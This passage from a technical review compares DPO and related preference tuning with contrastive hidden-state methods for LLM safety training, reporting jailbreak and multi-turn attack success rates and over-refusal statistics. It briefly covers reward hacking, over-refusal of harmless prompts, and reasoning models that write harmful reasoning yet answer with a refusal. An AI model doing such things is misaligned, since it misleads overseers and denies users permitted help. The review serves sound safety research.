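π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the frozen copy and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

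r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. The model's own probabilities can therefore take the place of the reward. With y⁺ as the preferred answer and y⁻ as the rejected one, the DPO loss is

L = −ln σ(β [ln(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − ln(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x))]),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

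Before training, both ratios are 1, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Suppose training makes the refusal e² (about 7) times more probable and the burglary instructions e³ (about 20) times less probable. The bracket is then 2 − (−3) = 5. With β = 0.1, the loss is −ln σ(0.5) = 0.474. If the bracket reached 50, the loss would be 0.007. Unlike the triplet loss, which is exactly zero once its margin is met, the DPO loss never reaches zero, but its gradient shrinks as the bracket grows.

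The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. If the refusal became e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times less probable and the instructions e¹⁵ times less probable, the bracket would still be 5 and the loss still 0.474. Some other reply would have gained the lost probability, and the formula doesn't determine which.

### Two answers or two prompts

A developer could use DPO to train a model to distinguish a question about breaking into a house from one about breaking into publishing. One training pair would rank a refusal above burglary instructions, and another would rank careers advice above a refusal. But no term of the DPO loss compares the two questions, so the model has to learn the difference from two separate corrections to the same parameters. DCR uses a single term to push the two questions' hidden states apart, but it needs a second stage to teach the model what to reply.

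| | DPO | Contrastive training of representations |
|---|---|---|
| Each example | A prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer | A prompt alone, or with one answer |
| What the loss compares | The probabilities of two answers to one prompt | Hidden states of different samples, or of one sample before and after training |
| What the loss leaves open | The hidden states, and the probability of any third reply | What the model writes in response to a harmful prompt |

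Training leaves the model's reply unspecified only when it uses the representation loss alone. GOAL and the method of Chua and colleagues also train on written answers.

Preference pairs take more work to collect, because each harmful prompt needs a harmful answer as well as a refusal. For their DPO baseline, Yousefpour and colleagues had an uncensored open model write the harmful answers. Circuit breaking and the triplet loss need harmful answers too, but not a matching refusal for each. DCR's contrastive stage needs no answers. KTO and BCO, two methods related to DPO, also avoid pairs by training on single answers labelled good or bad.

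DPO and the representation losses require similar kinds of computation. Both compare the model with a frozen copy of itself, and both can train a LoRA correction instead of the full model. In the *X-Boundary* experiments (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), DPO and circuit breaking each ran on a single A100 processor for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training takes more computation when the model has to write new answers along the way, as in RLHF, or when the developer attacks it to find hard negatives, as Simko and colleagues do.

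*Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well a model trained with its method handles prompts unlike those it has seen, compared with one trained on an explicit reward. This matters for safety because jailbreak prompts are often unlike those seen in training.

### Does preference tuning separate the prompts anyway?

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* that preference tuning already moves harmful and harmless prompts apart inside the model. If so, a separate loss on hidden states might add little.

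They start from two distributions of prompts with answers, an aligned one that the developer wants the model to follow and an unaligned one to avoid. A divergence measures how much two distributions differ. One example is total variation (TV), which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Haldar and colleagues prove that the lowest loss KTO can reach is

L_KTO = 1 − TV(aligned, unaligned).

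Suppose that 90% of the aligned answers to a question are refusals, compared with 30% of the unaligned ones, and that the rest of both are the same helpful reply. The total variation between the two distributions is 0.6, so the loss cannot fall below 0.4. Minimizing the loss therefore amounts to estimating how different the distributions are. Minimizing BCO's loss likewise estimates another standard measure of difference, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For DPO, the researchers prove only a bound. In simulations, the quantity that DPO estimates stops growing sooner than the others as the two distributions become more different, and the researchers expect this to make DPO less suitable for safety training.

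The next step concerns the trained model's probabilities. Haldar and colleagues call a method "alignment consistent" if the best model it can produce multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on

R(x, y) = p_aligned(y | x) / p_unaligned(y | x),

and that never falls as R rises. They prove that KTO and BCO have this property. From it they derive that a classifier built from the trained model's answer probabilities labels every prompt correctly as safe or harmful.

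This result assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that every prompt is clearly either safe or harmful. It doesn't cover DPO or RLHF, because Haldar and colleagues could not prove that DPO is alignment consistent and rely on its practical success instead. The classifier also averages over a set of answers chosen according to the prompt's true label, namely compliant answers for a safe prompt and refusals for a harmful one, so it can't be used on a prompt whose label is unknown. The theorem is about answer probabilities, so it does not establish where the hidden states go.

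Haldar and colleagues measured the separation between the hidden states of safe and harmful prompts in five models using the Bhattacharyya distance, which is 0 when two clusters coincide and grows as they overlap less. Their own training method, KLDO, is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

| Distance between safe and harmful prompts | Before | DPO | KTO | BCO | KLDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
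| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.10 | 2.91 | 3.71 | 6.50 | 5.75 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.01 | 3.67 | 4.06 | 3.43 | 4.42 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.76 | 2.91 | 10.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.10 | 2.02 | 5.01 | 8.94 | 5.98 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.17 | 4.10 | 4.25 | 11.77 | 9.19 |

KTO, BCO and KLDO increased the distance in every model. DPO increased it clearly in three models, barely in Gemma, and not in Mistral. The Mistral model trained with DPO still complied with 88% of harmful AdvBench requests, so the training had largely failed to teach it to refuse.

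Across the trained models, a larger distance was associated with a lower attack success rate, but the correlation of −0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. In Llama 2 7B, for example, BCO produced a slightly smaller distance than DPO, but the model complied with none of the AdvBench requests after BCO and 21% after DPO. AdvBench is a list of plain harmful requests, so the attack success rate may reflect ordinary refusal more than resistance to jailbreaks.

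### Refusals as the rejected answer

Haldar and colleagues also examine which pairs of answers to train on. For a safe prompt, the rejected answer in ordinary preference data is helpful but worse than the preferred one, while in what they call compliance-refusal data it is a refusal. For a harmful prompt, both kinds of data prefer a refusal to a harmful answer.

In compliance-refusal data, the same sentence, "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request", is the preferred answer to every harmful prompt and the rejected answer to every safe one. A model that made this sentence more probable everywhere would do badly on the safe prompts. To lower the loss on both halves of the data, it has to respond differently to harmful and safe prompts. The choice of answers therefore adds a contrast between prompts that ordinary preference data lacks, because ordinary data contains no examples where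 refusing is wrong.

Haldar and colleagues tested the two kinds of data on Llama 3.2 1B, using the same prompts for both.

| Llama 3.2 1B | Distance, preference data | Distance, compliance-refusal data | Attack success, preference data | Attack success, compliance-refusal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.53 | 2.91 | 8.8% | 6.2% |
| KTO | 2.91 | 3.71 | 32.1% | 13.3% |
| BCO | 2.79 | 6.50 | 9.8% | 4.7% |
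| KLDO | 2.53 | 5.75 | 22.1% | 10.8% |

Compliance-refusal data improved both measures for every method, though DPO improved least. The test covers only one small model, and its safe prompts came from an Alpaca collection. The model could lower the loss by recognising the style of Alpaca, as with the contrast between harmful and ordinary prompts. A developer worried about over-refusal would want to add pseudo-harmful prompts and mark a helpful answer as preferred to a refusal.

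Some evidence suggests that preference tuning does not separate these harder prompts. Lu, Liu and colleagues plotted the hidden states of Llama 3 8B at layer 10 after training it with DPO on harmful conversations. Some pseudo-harmful prompts with helpful answers still overlapped with harmful ones. They found the same overlap after supervised fine-tuning and circuit breaking. As with the plots by Chen and colleagues, the overlap is weak evidence because the plots show only two dimensions.

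*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) extends the divergence account to reinforcement learning, with experiments on models of up to 7 billion parameters. It reports that combining reinforcement learning with preference-based training reduced reward hacking in safety training. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns high scores from a reward model without behaving as intended.

### DPO against RepBend

The central studies of contrastive training don't show that it works better than preference tuning. Simko and colleagues compare the triplet loss mainly with other representation methods, and the studies of DCR and GOAL use supervised fine-tuning and steering as their main baselines. Several of the chat models in these experiments, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 Chat, had already been preference-tuned. Improvements on those models therefore come on top of preference tuning and provide little evidence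 about whether contrastive training could replace it.

Yousefpour and colleagues included DPO in their tests of RepBend. In the table below, the HarmBench requests are plain, while WildGuardTest mixes plain requests with jailbreaks. The harmless prompts come from WildJailbreak and are written to look like jailbreaks.

| | Mistral 7B, answers HarmBench | Mistral 7B, answers WildGuardTest | Mistral 7B, answers harmless prompts | Llama 3 8B, answers HarmBench | Llama 3 8B, answers WildGuardTest | Llama 3 8B, answers harmless prompts |
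|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.9% | 53.0% | 100% | 22.2% | 15.5% | 92.0% |
| SFT | 4.7% | 15.5% | 96.8% | 1.6% | 10.2% | 90.8% |
| DPO | 25.6% | 36.5% | 99.6% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 28.4% |
| Circuit breaking | 16.3% | 16.3% | 97.6% | 3.8% | 7.9% | 89.2% |
| RepBend | 1.6% | 9.0% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 89.2% |

The Mistral model trained with DPO answered almost every harmless prompt but also a quarter of the plain harmful requests. The Llama model trained with DPO gave the fewest harmful answers on WildGuardTest, but it answered only 28% of the harmless prompts.

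The training data may explain the Llama result. The DPO pairs came from 10,000 harmful WildJailbreak requests, with the safe answer always preferred. If these were the only pairs, the data included no case in which answering was better than refusing. RepBend's training also included ordinary conversations and harmless requests. Yousefpour and colleagues also searched over many settings for RepBend but list a single configuration for DPO. The comparison is good evidence against DPO on one-sided data, but weaker evidence against DPO in general.

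The full set of attacks wasn't run on a model trained with DPO, but it was run on one trained with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a relative of DPO that makes harmful answers less probable and needs no preferred answer to each prompt. NPO did slightly better than RepBend against five sets of harmful requests and attacks that don't require access to the model's internals. On Llama 3, the average success rate of these attacks was 1.1% for NPO and 3.0% for RepBend. NPO did much worse against three attacks that use the model's internals or begin its answer for it, with an average of 26.5%, compared with 3.3% for RepBend. The pattern on Mistral was similar, with 13.6% for NPO and 2.8% for RepBend on these three attacks.

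Yousefpour and colleagues attribute this to NPO changing only the model's outputs. This is reasonable, because an attack that begins the harmful answer bypasses the point at which the model would have refused. But training on hidden states does not guarantee protection. In their tests on Mistral, attacks on the input vectors succeeded 56% of the time against circuit breaking and 22% against NPO. The same type of attack succeeded only 3% of the time against RepBend on Llama 3, but Simko and colleagues reached 73% against the published RepBend model, counting the best of six configurations. Much of RepBend's advantage may therefore depend on how hard the attacker tries.

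NPO also caused heavy over-refusal. Mistral answered 70% of the harmless prompts after NPO, and Llama 3 answered 43%.

### DPO against multi-turn jailbreaks

Lu, Liu and colleagues compared DPO with circuit breaking and X-Boundary. X-Boundary adds a term to circuit breaking that pushes the representations of refusals away from those of answered pseudo-harmful prompts. The comparison used three attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. Each cell below gives the average success rate of the attacks, followed by the average refusal rate on four sets of pseudo-harmful prompts.

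| Attack success / refusals of harmless prompts | Original | DPO | Circuit breaking | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2% / 9.4% | 12.2% / 26.7% | 9.0% / 34.8% | 9.2% / 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.2% / 8.2% | 24.7% / 22.8% | 11.0% / 31.1% | 13.7% / 11.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% / 12.1% | 30.5% / 30.5% | 12.8% / 45.6% | 14.5% / 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.0% / 4.8% | 43.8% / 7.9% | 12.0% / 47.8% | 14.0% / 7.8% |

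Circuit breaking protected all four models better than DPO did, but it also made them refuse more harmless prompts. Two of its four refusal rates for Qwen2.5 14B are identical to those for supervised fine-tuning, which may be a copying error. X-Boundary protected the models nearly as well as circuit breaking did. It caused far fewer refusals of harmless prompts than DPO on the first three models and about as many on the fourth.

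DPO worked about as well as the representation methods on plain HarmBench requests. Llama 3 complied with 0.8% of them after DPO, 1.7% after circuit breaking and 1.3% after X-Boundary. Mistral complied with 13.3% after each of the three methods. Training on hidden states had an advantage mainly under attack, as it did in the comparison between NPO and RepBend.

X-Boundary's low refusal rates come partly from its training data, not only from its loss. The data included 50 to 500 pseudo-harmful prompts from OR-Bench with helpful answers, and Lu, Liu and colleagues chose the number separately for each model. DPO received none of these prompts. Their ablation lets readers separate the effect of the prompts from that of the loss term.

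| Average refusals of harmless prompts | Circuit breaking with multi-turn data | With pseudo-harmful prompts added | With the extra loss term as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 19.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.0% | 19.4% | 11.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.6% | 28.2% | 19.8% |

The added prompts account for between 60% and 75% of the improvement, and the loss term for the rest. On Mistral, adding the prompts alone raised one attack's success rate from 11.5% to 30%, and adding the loss term brought it back down to 13.5%. Still, this experiment can't rule out that DPO with the same pseudo-harmful prompts would have come much closer to X-Boundary. Circuit breaking and X-Boundary also used a collection of single-turn harmful samples, so the harmful data differed too.

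Circuit breaking lost its clear advantage over DPO on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the success rate of plain HarmBench requests fell from 55% to 17.5% with DPO but only to 53% with circuit breaking. DPO also did better against both multi-turn attacks that Lu, Liu and colleagues tried on this model. In the corresponding Qwen 7B model, DPO did better on plain requests and one attack, and circuit breaking did better on the other. X-Boundary gave the most protection on both models. Its effect on harmless prompts is uncertain because the paper lists the same four refusal rates for both models, which is probably another copying error.

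Lu, Liu and colleagues expect developers to use X-Boundary together with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, rather than as a replacement for preference tuning.

### Contrast as a reward

*Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* combines the two approaches in CRAFT, a method for reasoning models. Such a model can write harmful material in its reasoning and still end with a refusal. Training based only on the final answer would reward this, so CRAFT also rewards the model according to its hidden state at the end of the reasoning.

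The contrastive stage comes first. It uses reasoning written in response to 2,500 harmful prompts, with each piece labelled safe, unsafe or "rethink", the last for cases that aren't clearly harmful but need reconsideration. A small added network turns the hidden state of the last reasoning token into a vector z of length 1, and each label has a centre μ. The main loss is a triplet loss with these centres as positive and negative:

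max(0, η − z·μ_safe + z·μ_unsafe) + γ(1 − z·μ_rethink),

where η is the margin and γ is a weight. If η is 0.5, and a safe piece of reasoning has a similarity of 0.6 to the safe centre and 0.3 to the unsafe one, the triplet part is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.2. As printed, the formula pulls all reasoning towards the safe centre, including the unsafe kind. The description makes sense only if the two centres trade places for unsafe reasoning, and if the last term applies to the "rethink" cases.

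Two further losses make paraphrases of the same reasoning similar and train a scorer that estimates from z how safe the reasoning is.

The second stage uses a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes several replies to a prompt, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more probable. The score adds up three weighted rewards. One is for a hidden state close to the safe and "rethink" centres and far from the unsafe one. Another is for a final answer that StrongREJECT rates as safe. The third is for agreement between the hidden state and the answer:

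R_cons = 1 − |p_z − p_y|,

where p_z is the safety score from the hidden state and p_y is the score from the text. A safe answer (0.95) after unsafe-looking reasoning (0.2) earns only 0.25. An unsafe answer after equally unsafe reasoning would earn the full 1, so this reward works only alongside the other two.

The paper offers a proof that the agreement reward rules out models that reason unsafely and answer safely. The proof assumes that training can always shift the hidden state slightly without changing anything the model writes. But the same kind of shift could make the hidden state look safe while the model writes the same harmful reasoning. The theorem limits the mismatch between two scores but doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is safe.

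The tests used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. None of the six comparison methods was plain DPO or RLHF. The closest to these is IPO, which replaces unsafe reasoning steps with safer ones and trains the model to prefer the corrected version. RealSafe uses supervised fine-tuning on safe reasoning. Each score below is the average of two benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is safer.

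| | Llama 8B, reasoning | Llama 8B, answers | Qwen3 4B, reasoning | Qwen3 4B, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.661 | 0.473 | 0.649 | 0.400 |
| RealSafe | 0.277 | 0.031 | 0.242 | 0.124 |
| IPO | 0.112 | 0.056 | 0.178 | 0.082 |
| CRAFT | 0.096 | 0.029 | 0.139 | 0.060 |

CRAFT lowered the original models' reasoning scores by 82.1% and their answer scores by 89.6% on average. (The conference abstract of *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* gives 79.0% and 87.7%.) IPO achieved most of the same improvement, scoring within 0.02 to 0.04 of CRAFT in every column. RealSafe, which uses neither a contrastive loss nor reinforcement learning, did almost as well on Llama's final answers.

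StrongREJECT supplied part of the reward and also scored the final answers, which could favour CRAFT. So the researchers repeated one benchmark with Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, and CRAFT again had the best average. But Llama Guard had helped check the labels for the contrastive stage, so it wasn't fully independent either.

An ablation on Qwen3 comes closest to testing whether the hidden states matter. Averaged over reasoning and answers, the original model scored 0.524 and full CRAFT scored 0.099. The two rewards that depend on hidden states can't be computed without the contrastive stage, so the version without it used reinforcement learning on the final answer alone. It scored 0.423, much worse than full CRAFT, but this output-only version seems unusually weak. Its answers on JailbreakBench improved only from 0.370 to 0.260, even though training directly rewarded safe answers,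 while IPO reached 0.093. A better-trained version might have narrowed the gap with full CRAFT.

CRAFT didn't harm the models' mathematics and programming overall. The average score on four tests rose from 0.437 to 0.481 for Llama and from 0.569 to 0.602 for Qwen3. CRAFT requires substantial computation and a separate contrastive stage for each model family, because the centres learned in one family don't carry over to another. The researchers have not tested it against an attacker who knows about the hidden-state scorer and tries to fool it. They noticed that training only on safety data caused over-refusal and added harmless prompts to counter it, but they report no test of whether this worked.
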